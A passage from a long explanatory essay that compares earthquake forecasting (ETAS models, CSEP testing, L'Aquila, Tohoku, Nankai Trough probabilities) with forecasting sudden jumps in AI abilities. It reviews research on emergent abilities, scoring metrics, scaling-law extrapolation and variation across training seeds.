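The Poisson assumption fails over days and weeks because one earthquake often triggers others. The number of aftershocks rises exponentially with the magnitude of the main earthquake, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it. Ten days after a large earthquake, aftershocks are about a tenth as frequent as they were after one day.

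The epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model combines these two patterns with the Gutenberg-Richter relation. In a common version, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The first term, μ, is the constant background rate. The sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake i, with magnitude Mᵢ at time tᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude included. Researchers estimate K, α, c and p from past earthquakes, and p is usually near 1. Aftershocks can trigger more aftershocks, as infected people in an epidemic can infect others.

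Every new earthquake in the model gets its magnitude from the same Gutenberg-Richter curve, so a small earthquake occasionally triggers a larger one and is afterwards called a foreshock. Max Wyss argued that foreshocks are a symptom of some preparatory process. The model offers a way to test this, because if he is right, foreshocks should be more common than ordinary triggering can explain.

In Italy, foreshocks were about as common as an ETAS model predicts. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (ICEF), 6 of the 26 major Italian earthquakes in the previous 60 years (23%) had a foreshock within three days and 10 km, compared with 24% in the model. A sample of 26 is too small to rule out a modest excess of foreshocks. On certain faults along mid-ocean ridges, however, foreshocks are far more common relative to aftershocks than ETAS implies, and simple methods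 based on them can raise the estimated probability of a large earthquake by a factor of about 1,000. Some faults thus give much better warning than others, and the same could be true of AI abilities.

### Testing forecasts on future earthquakes

A model can fit past earthquakes well because its developers adjusted it to fit them. Testing it on future earthquakes takes years, and researchers often change their models before the test is over. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international partnership that grew out of a Californian project begun in 2006, tries to prevent this.

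Researchers submit a model, preferably as computer code, and an independent centre runs it. The centre fixes the region, the earthquake catalogue and the scoring method beforehand. The researchers may use past data to set up the model, but they cannot change it after the experiment starts, and they take no part in the scoring. Anyone who repeats the experiment should get the same result. Researchers entered more than 30 models in the Italian experiment, which began in August 2009.

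By 2011, daily ETAS forecasts had shown probability gains of roughly 10 to 100 over long-term rates in calculations on past earthquake sequences in California and Italy. ICEF reported that some tests on earthquakes that happened after the forecasts were made had confirmed gains of this size, including CSEP's experiments in California and daily aftershock forecasts in central Italy.

More ambitious methods did worse. One, pattern informatics, looks for unusual changes in the rate of small earthquakes. Its developers reported good results, but an independent analysis of California found that it was not significantly better than a simple map of past earthquakes. Methods that looked for subtler patterns in the timing and location of small earthquakes also showed no significant skill when tested on later earthquakes.

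AI forecasters could adopt most of CSEP's rules. Before a new model finishes training, they could give an independent group their code, the list of abilities they will forecast, and the rule for scoring the forecasts.

### L'Aquila

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Residents felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, made several unofficial predictions based on radon measurements. At least two, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms, but they caused widespread public concern.

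The largest earthquake so far, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March. The next day Italy's official advisory body on major risks met and concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure precursor of a strong one. This was correct, but it gave residents no information about how much the probability of a strong earthquake had risen. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable. ICEF found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of it.

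Researchers later calculated that an ETAS model run the day before would have given an earthquake of that size 5 to 25 times its usual probability within an area of about 3,600 square kilometres. In the much smaller area where the foreshocks had occurred, the probability was about 100 times higher than usual, but still well below 1% for that day. Another method, based on how often foreshocks precede large earthquakes, gave a probability of about 0.8% over three days.

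The long-term hazard map had been more useful. Published in 2004, it showed the area as one of the most dangerous in Italy, even though geologists had only roughly mapped the fault that later broke and had left it out of the national database of earthquake sources. The map did not show that 2009 would be unusual, but owners and officials had five years after its publication to strengthen buildings.

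After the L'Aquila earthquake, Italy appointed the ten geoscientists of ICEF, who concluded that nobody had found a diagnostic precursor for that earthquake or any other. Two instruments about 20 km from the epicentre, which measured tiny changes in the shape of the ground, had recorded no warning signal. Any slip on the fault beforehand had less than one two-millionth of the main earthquake's seismic moment, a standard measure of size. ICEF wanted basic research on precursors to continue, partly because weak physical signals might still improve probability forecasts.

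ICEF advised Italy to develop these forecasts and publish them continuously, including in quiet periods. It wanted officials to decide in advance what to do when the probability passed certain thresholds, and an independent panel to interpret the forecasts. It also recommended testing every model in use against past and future earthquakes, and comparing it with the long-term rates. None of the six countries ICEF examined had a complete national system of this kind.

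ICEF admitted that its approach was seriously limited because the daily probability of a large earthquake usually stays below 1%, even after rising steeply. Even for Italy as a whole, the long-term forecast gave about a 15% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within a year, or roughly 0.04% on an average day. The daily figure is little help to someone deciding whether to close a school tomorrow, though engineers can use the yearly figure because a building stands for decades.

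Some authorities do issue warnings at such times. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off south-western Japan led the Japan Meteorological Agency to issue its first "megaquake" alert. It lifted the call for extra precautions a week later, according to *Damage Projections for Nankai Trough and Greater Tokyo Earthquakes*, an overview by Nippon.com.

### The earthquake that Japan's map left out

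Long-term forecasting failed much more clearly with the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck off the Tohoku coast of north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011. The tsunami swept over 10-metre sea walls and crippled nuclear power plants. More than 19,000 people died or went missing.

*Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) examined what had gone wrong. Japan's official forecasters had given a 99% probability of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years off Miyagi, part of this coast. The actual earthquake released about 150 times as much energy. The 2010 national map gave a less than 0.1% chance of strong shaking ("6-lower" on Japan's scale) in 30 years, which implies an average wait of more than 30,000 years. Shaking of that strength occurred within two years.

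The forecasters had divided the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another, into segments. They expected earthquakes no larger than about magnitude 8 because they assumed that neighbouring segments would not break together, but in 2011 five broke at once.

A popular theory had made this assumption seem reasonable. In 1980 researchers compared the largest known earthquakes at different trenches and found magnitude 9 events only where young plates were sinking quickly. Younger plates are more buoyant, so researchers thought they might press harder against the plate above and build up more strain. The plate sinking off Tohoku was too old to fit this pattern.

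The pattern arose largely by chance, because the record was short. The world has fewer than one magnitude 9 earthquake per decade, and instruments have measured them reliably only since about 1950. If a trench has one every 1,000 years on average, there is a 67% chance that 400 years of written records contain none, so their absence is weak evidence that they cannot happen there. Regions outside Japan have the same problem. USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* warns that earthquake catalogues may be too short to represent large earthquakes that recur only after hundreds or thousands of years.

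Contrary evidence was available, so bad luck does not fully explain the mistake. In 2004 a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck off Sumatra, where the theory allowed for about magnitude 8. By 2007 researchers had found that the relationship behind the theory disappeared with better data. Geologists had described deposits from a huge tsunami that struck the Tohoku coast in 869, and GPS measurements showed strain building up faster than the official view implied. The mapmakers had not yet taken all this into account. Forecasters who treat the largest AI jump so far as the largest possible would make a similar mistake, with a much shorter record.

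### Comparing the maps with simpler ones

Tohoku was one of several surprises. Stein, Geller and Liu (2011), in *Bad Assumptions or Bad Luck*, pointed out that the destructive earthquakes in Wenchuan, China, in 2008 and Haiti in 2010 also struck faults that experts had rated as low hazard. A global map from 1999 showed a prominent danger zone around El Asnam, Algeria, where a large earthquake had struck in 1980, but the next large earthquakes in North Africa, in 2003 and 2004, happened elsewhere. In northern China, no section of fault had broken twice in 2,000 years of large earthquakes. A short record can therefore lead mapmakers to exaggerate the danger where an earthquake has just happened and underestimate it in other places.

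The critics expected mapmakers to reply that a probability map allows for rare events, so a few large earthquakes in low-hazard areas cannot refute it. This defence is partly reasonable. A map covers thousands of places, and some of them should eventually experience shaking that was very unlikely at any one of them, so collecting only these cases afterwards would make even a good map look bad. But if mapmakers could excuse every surprise this way, nobody could ever show that a map was wrong. The critics therefore wanted to compare maps, over as many places and years as possible, with simple alternatives, including a map that shows the same hazard everywhere.

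Arthur Frankel of the US Geological Survey responded to the 2012 paper in *Comment on “Why earthquake hazard maps often fail”* (2013). Brooks, Stein and Spencer then made the kind of comparison the critics had asked for in *Comparing the Performance of Japan’s Earthquake Hazard Maps* (2016). They used a 510-year record of shaking in Japan to compare the national maps with uniform and randomised maps.

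The result depended on how Brooks and colleagues scored the maps. A hazard map shows a level of shaking that each place has a certain chance of exceeding, so about that fraction of places should exceed their level. By this measure, the uniform and randomised maps both did better than the official ones. The official maps did better when scored by the squared difference between the map's level and the strongest shaking at each place.

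For example, suppose the strongest shaking in four towns is 2, 2, 8 and 8 on some scale, and a map is meant to show levels that the shaking will exceed in half the towns. A map showing 3, 3, 9 and 9 correctly separates the dangerous towns from the safe ones and is off by only 1 in each, but the shaking doesn't exceed the mapped level in any town, when it should in two. If the map instead shows 5 everywhere, the shaking exceeds that level in exactly two towns, but the map is off by 3 in every town and doesn't show which towns to protect first.

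The official maps therefore seem to contain information about where shaking is strongest, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The favourable result needs some caution, because most of the 510 years came before the maps, and the mapmakers already knew about many of the earthquakes. Similarly, an AI forecaster might correctly rank which abilities are most likely to jump but give probabilities that are much too high or too low.

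### Two probabilities for the Nankai Trough

In January 2025, the Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee put the probability of a great earthquake in the Nankai Trough within 30 years at about 80%, up from 60–70% in 2013. On 26 September 2025, the committee replaced this figure with two ranges for the same earthquake and period, "60–90% or higher" and "20–50%". According to JST's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025), this was the first time it had listed two probabilities for one earthquake.

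The original 80% came from a time-predictable model, in which a larger earthquake releases more strain, so the wait for the next one is longer. Researchers estimated the strain released from how far the ground rose at Murotsu, a port on the island of Shikoku. They had measurements for only three earthquakes, in 1707, 1854 and 1946. The ground rose most in 1707, and the next earthquake came 147 years later. After the smaller rise in 1854, the wait was 92 years. The rise in 1946 was also relatively small, so the model implies that the next earthquake should come fairly soon.

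This reasoning depends heavily on the accuracy of old measurements. If the wait is proportional to the rise, a 20% error in the rise means a 20% error in the expected wait, or about 20 years if that wait is a century. Newer research had found errors in the Murotsu data, so the committee allowed for uncertainty in the measurements and combined the time-predictable model with the Brownian passage time (BPT) model. The resulting probability was "60–90% or higher". The STAR-E Project's *New developments in space-time earthquake forecasting and monitoring* (2025) traces the revised method to statistical studies published in 2002 and 2011.

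The committee calculated the "20–50%" range using only the BPT model, which it also uses for faults elsewhere in Japan. In this model, strain builds up at a steady average rate with random ups and downs, and an earthquake happens when it reaches a limit. The calculation uses the dates of past earthquakes but not the ground measurements at Murotsu. Critics had asked whether the official probability was high only because the committee used a special model for the Nankai Trough. The lower range suggests that the special model was much of the reason.

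A third model, a Poisson calculation that ignores how long ago the last great earthquake happened, would give a still lower probability. Historians know of at least nine great earthquakes in the trough from 684 to 1946. If the list is complete, the average interval is about 158 years, and the model gives a 17% chance of another in the next 30 years. These probabilities differ so much mainly because the models make different assumptions about how strain builds up.

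The committee said it could not determine which of its two models was scientifically better. It preferred to emphasise the higher range, on the principle that people should act when in doubt. This is a policy judgement about the consequences of being unprepared, and it does not make the higher range more likely to be correct. JST also warns against merging the two into a single range of 20–90%. The committee places both ranges in its highest danger category, which officially starts at 26%, although the lower range begins below that. The government continued its preparations, including a plan to cut the worst-case death toll of 298,000 by 80% within ten years.

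More earthquakes could show which model is better, but the Nankai Trough has only about one great earthquake a century. Jumps in AI capability happen more often, so forecasters could compare forecasting models within years, as long as the causes of the jumps do not change too much.

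## What test scores across model sizes show about emergent abilities

AI researchers can test models of several sizes and plot how scores change with size. Since 2022 they have disagreed about whether these curves show abilities that appear suddenly or gradual progress that the scoring hides. If small models do make hidden progress, forecasters could measure it as an early sign of abilities in larger models.

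### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

*Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests for language models from 450 researchers at 132 institutions. Scores usually rose gradually and predictably with model size on tests that mostly required knowledge or memory. On other tests, scores stayed low until models reached a certain size and then rose sharply. Many of these tests involved several steps or used brittle metrics, scoring rules that can give no marks to an answer with a small mistake.

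In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic similarly pointed out that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's accuracy rose from less than 1% in models with fewer than 6 billion parameters to 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The researchers compared this difference in predictability to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

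They also pointed out that developers may not know about a language model's ability until somebody happens to try it, because people can ask the model for almost anything. Players of AI Dungeon, a video game that used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-playing, found that they could get the model to discuss any subject. Forecasters can't predict such unknown abilities by extrapolating test scores, because they only have scores for tests that somebody has thought of.

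Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They thought such abilities were unpredictable because scores that stay at chance don't show when they will start to rise.

One example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did substantially better. Another example is Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that their type of model was unsuitable and suggested training a different type at a similar size. Google later beat chance with PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Nobody could have known from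 the earlier scores that about five times Chinchilla's compute would be enough.

Factors other than model size also affect test scores. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, but a PaLM model with only 62 billion scored higher.

Some of these jumps also look sharper than the data justify, because researchers tested few models in the range where scores rose. Ganguli and colleagues cite DeepMind's Gopher models, which scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion, almost fifty times that size. These scores can't show whether the improvement in between was sudden.

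### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the reported jumps. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p²⁰.

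| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, while the number of perfect answers barely changes at first and then rises rapidly.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. They assume that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N, so that it equals (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. Because the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting all L tokens right is:

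exact-match accuracy ≈ e^(−L × (N/c)^α)

For example, suppose a model has a per-token accuracy of 0.80 and the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size. Over four such increases, the chance of a perfect 20-token answer rises from 1% to 11%, 33%, 57% and 76%. A model a tenth the size of the first would give a perfect answer about once in 7,500 attempts. On a test with a few hundred questions, it would almost certainly score zero, and the chart would seem to show an ability appearing suddenly, even though the loss follows the same power law throughout.

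The researchers tested this account by having GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they required exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, remove or change to correct them, and performance improved smoothly. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models sometimes got the exact answer, more often than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula implies, although mistakes are not really independent.

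Schaeffer and colleagues then examined earlier claims of emergent abilities on BIG-bench. Two of the 39 main metrics used there, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives a model one mark if it finds the correct option the most probable and zero otherwise. The 92% figure alone doesn't show that the metrics caused the apparent abilities, because if most of the tests used one of these two metrics, most emergent abilities would have shown up under them whatever the cause.

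Their point about chance is stronger. Over 200 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, give more than 80,000 curves, and some will appear to jump by chance. Seismologists had the same problem when they searched old records for earthquake precursors.

The researchers also deliberately made abilities appear to emerge suddenly. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

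This explanation is convincing for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers, but Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, the probability small models gave to correct answers rose steadily with model size while their scores stayed near chance. But this did not let them predict the size at which scores would rise. They also argued that the lack of partial credit could not fully explain emergence, because many emergent abilities appear on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

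### Tests that stay flat under finer scoring

Multiple-choice scoring can still hide progress, since a model may give the correct option more and more probability without yet ranking it first. A fair test of the metric argument must therefore use the probabilities themselves. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters each. They gave the models 12 tests and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of size.

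Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models began to do better than guessing only once loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests were simply harder than the others.

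They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave the correct option. The curves were still flat until the loss reached roughly the same point. They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had used to make jumps disappear. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better.

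The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. A model that always puts all its probability on option A is right a quarter of the time and gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75, which is much better, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows real ability, and the models did not achieve one until their loss passed the threshold. Du and colleagues think the same problem affects the smooth Brier curves in the Stanford study, where they estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. Their estimate depends on an assumption about how the Stanford researchers scaled the scores.

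Du and colleagues make a good case that finer scoring does not remove every threshold. But their curves bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, so they are less abrupt than you would expect from the word "emergent". The evidence for the threshold comes from one group's models and one body of text. The researchers could not check it on two other model families, because the Pythia models never did better than chance on MMLU or the word problems, and nobody had published intermediate checkpoints for LLaMA. Loss also depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, so another developer could not use a loss of 2.2 as a warning level. A flat score may also only mean that the score is too coarse, which is why other researchers have looked for earlier signs in different measurements.

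Sometimes a finer score shows steady progress but does not measure what people care about. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and an almost correct attack on a web browser fails. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences. Quanta Magazine, reporting on their work, noted that other scientists did not think it fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps on one metric and improves smoothly on another. Whatever the answer, someone defending a browser would benefit from advance warning of a jump in the number of working attacks.

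### Smooth in hindsight, unpredictable in advance

People can draw a smooth curve through the scores of finished models and still be unable to predict the next model's score. The Stanford researchers, however, often describe changes as "smooth, continuous, predictable", as if the three went together.

The 20-token example shows why. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to get 95% of tokens right, give or take two percentage points. This is a good forecast of per-token accuracy, but it puts the chance of a perfect answer anywhere from 23% to 54%. She can safely predict that the ability will improve, but not whether the model will usually succeed or fail.

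Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues investigated in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They examined five model families on twelve well-known tests and measured, for each question, how closely the models' performance followed training compute. They first measured performance as the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions.

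They then counted only the probabilities of the options listed in the question and rescaled them to add up to 100%. The share of questions with such a close correlation fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score made little further difference, but switching to plain accuracy weakened the relationship again.

The wrong options make a model's multiple-choice answers hard to predict. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and each of three wrong options 1%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. It picks the correct one. A larger model gives the correct option 4%, but gives one of the wrong options 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the correct option, the measure that follows compute most closely, has doubled. To predict its answer, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option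 too. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

These fluctuations do not simply cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the correct one. The researchers found that probabilities on correct and wrong options tend to rise together, so it might be possible to fit a separate trend for each option of each question. They leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

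This result weakens the case that using continuous scores would make jumps in capability predictable. Continuous scores can remove a jump from a chart of existing models without making the next model's results much easier to predict.

### How often scores follow a trend

In 2024, Samir Gadre and colleagues trained models of many sizes on several large collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gadre's group found individual tasks hard to predict but saw clearer trends when they combined results from dozens of tasks. Similarly, seismologists can forecast how many earthquakes a region will have much better than they can predict any single one.

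The 2025 reanalysis by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably, used the data from Gadre's group. A task counted as predictable if its scores closely fitted a formula such as:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Researchers estimate the constants a, b and c for each task. If the formula fits, a forecaster can plot the scores against the exponential term and extend a straight line.

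Such a forecaster would go wrong on the other 28 tasks in different ways. In breakthrough scaling, the pattern people usually mean by emergence, scores follow an S-shaped curve, so a line through the flat early part misses the rise. In inverse scaling, scores get worse as the models' loss improves, and in nonmonotonic scaling, scores change direction. A forecaster who assumes steady improvement may get even the direction wrong in these two cases. The remaining tasks were noisy or had no trend. Sudden jumps are therefore only one of several reasons why forecasts from smaller models fail.

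The shape of some irregular curves may depend more on the experiment than on the ability being tested. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that used ten of the same tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's results showed no trend, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and their results showed a trend. On MMLU, scores rose in both projects, but the curves had different shapes. The projects differed in details such as model design, prompt wording and the number of worked examples in each prompt.

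Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. Gadre's group had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, another text collection. When researchers measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which set of models looked better.

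A forecaster should therefore check that a task has followed a trend in a given developer's models before extending that trend. This check is impossible for abilities that no model has yet shown, which may include the ones that worry people most. It also doesn't rule out a surprise, because a task that has followed a straight line so far may stop doing so at a larger size.

### Extrapolating the loss itself

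Most of these methods assume that forecasters know what the next model's loss will be, but researchers have also had trouble predicting loss from small models. Earlier surveys found that scaling laws fitted to models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable, which made large, expensive experiments seem unavoidable.

In 2026 Lourie and colleagues traced most of the trouble to poorly chosen hyperparameters. They drew settings at random and checked how many brought a model close to the lowest loss it could achieve. Only 7.9% did for models with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries just four random settings therefore has a 72% chance of finding none that come close for the smaller model, and a 27% chance for the larger one. The losses she records for small models will then be too high, by amounts that depend on luck, and a curve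 fitted to them may have the wrong shape.

When Lourie and colleagues tried 64 settings at each model size, the scaling law became visible but extrapolated poorly. With 256 settings, the fitted law accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model used in the fit. Other improvements had less effect on whether a law appeared, although gradually reducing the learning rate during training made the extrapolation far more precise. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale because one run with a billion parameters uses about as much compute as 65,000 runs with 4 million.

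This helps predict loss a short way ahead, but longer extrapolations remained unreliable. The researchers repeated the fit with independent samples, each based on 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The resulting curves agreed well near the data but differed more farther away, where a forecast depends mostly on the loss floor, E. Their estimates of E varied greatly.

The same uncertainty affected a practical comparison between two model designs. When the researchers let each design have its own E, one seemed likely to overtake the other at sizes larger than any they had tested, but it never did when they assumed that both had the same E. They recommend trusting scaling laws mainly near the range of the measured data.

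Small errors in E would also make it hard to predict when an ability will arrive from a loss threshold like the one Du and colleagues found. Suppose an ability appears at a loss that a forecaster thinks is 0.5 above the floor, and the loss above the floor is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.3. If the true floor is 0.1 higher than she thinks, the loss has to fall to 0.4 above it instead, which takes a model about 2.1 times larger than she expected. With a power of −0.1, the model would need to be about 9 times larger.

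### One training run at each size

Most curves in this debate also show only one training run at each model size, because training large models is so expensive. Neither better metrics nor better tuning can fix this weakness.

If a model can add three-digit numbers and the next smaller one cannot, the difference may be due to size. It may also be due to luck, and the larger model might have failed with a different seed (the number that sets its random starting values). A single run at each size cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also can't show whether a score midway between failure and success is typical of models that size or an average that hardly any of them would get. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to add with different seeds had scores that fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous metric, so changing the metric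 does not answer these questions.

A forecaster who sees one model fail and a larger one succeed does not know how likely either result was. To estimate that, researchers have to train each model many times.

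## How much of an emergent ability is chance: evidence from repeated training runs

Suppose a skill depends partly on luck, so that a small model learns it in 10% of training runs, a medium one in 40% and a large one in 80%. A laboratory trains one model of each size. The chance that only the large model learns the skill is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43%. The laboratory would then report a sharp threshold between the medium and large sizes, although no threshold exists.

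| Small | Medium | Large | Probability | Likely report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | 43% | The skill appears at the large size |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | 29% | The skill appears at the medium size |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | 11% | No model has the skill |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | 3% | Every model has the skill |
| Any other combination | | | 14% | A larger model lacks a skill that a smaller one has |

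Two laboratories that ran this experiment with different seeds would get the same three results only 29% of the time, so they could disagree about where the threshold lies even if neither had made a mistake. Even ten runs per size would leave a lot of doubt. If 4 of 10 medium models learned the skill, the 95% interval for the true chance of learning it would run from 12% to 74%.

### Hundreds of runs at each size

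Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard University trained small models of several sizes for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, published in 2025 and revised in 2026. At each size, they trained 250 models to count from one number to another and 200 to add two long numbers.

The models trained on counting sequences of at most 30 steps and on additions of numbers with at most 35 digits. The researchers then tested them on counting sequences of length 60 and on 40-digit additions. A model could pass only if it had learned a method that also works on longer problems.

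At many model sizes the scores fell into two groups, one low and one high, even though only the random seed differed between runs. The same experiment could show either a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on which seed the researchers followed across sizes. On the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score mostly rose gradually. So did the share of runs that got more than 20% of the answers right, and the average score of those runs.

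Strict scoring can create a jump, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously as a model improves. The addition scores still formed two groups. On the counting task, the failing models' scores were more spread out, but the split was still visible at the model sizes where it had been clearest.

These experiments do show a real threshold in the size at which success becomes possible. Single-layer models failed on the longer counting sequences at every width tested. On the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. An attention head is a component that picks out which earlier tokens matter for the current one. But most runs still failed until models were considerably larger.

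A developer who trains one model at each size will therefore probably overestimate the minimum size needed for an ability. If 10% of runs at some size succeed, she would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A single failed run is weak evidence that models of that size can't learn a dangerous skill.

Chance can also make ability seem to decline as models grow. As the counting models became wider, their average accuracy first fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving with width, but at some intermediate widths fewer runs succeeded. The same effect might explain some of the downstream tasks on which larger models do worse.

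### Repeating part of a language model's training

For larger language models, Zhao and colleagues used a method that required less compute. They took two already trained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with different random numbers each time.

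When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not give a valid option. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models had no group near zero at 10%, but they split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer MMLU questions.

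The researchers checked the split at 10% with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. They ran it on the models' MMLU loss, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have produced the result. If the true distribution had one peak, a departure this large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. The loss on the training text, by contrast, had one smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a forecaster could not have used it to tell that there were two groups.

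This shortcut is an imperfect substitute for full training. All 80 models inherited nearly everything from one original, so the experiment leaves out any luck in the earlier training. It might also exaggerate the role of luck, because a model rebuilding a damaged layer from limited data may get stuck in ways that an ordinary model would not. The skill was also modest, since the successful models mainly relearned how to answer in the right format and did not fully recover the original model's knowledge.

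Size may not be the only reason the larger models were more reliable, because they went through their training data five times and the smaller ones only twice. The number of runs is also unclear, since the main description gives 80 for each mixture but an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. With 80 successes in 80 runs, the chance of failure is probably below 4%, but with 20 successes in 20 runs, it could be as high as 14%.

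Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per setting. To turn "The cat that can't swim is hungry" into a question, a model should move "is" to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Can't the cat that swim is hungry?" The training examples fitted both rules. Most three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

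### Repeating the whole of pre-training

A few groups have repeated pre-training from scratch on ordinary text. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The ability emerged when a model learned the attention patterns that the task requires. The timing varied from seed to seed, but it was earlier on average in larger models.

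This agrees with the Harvard results and doesn't depend on replacing layers. But the test was very simple, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

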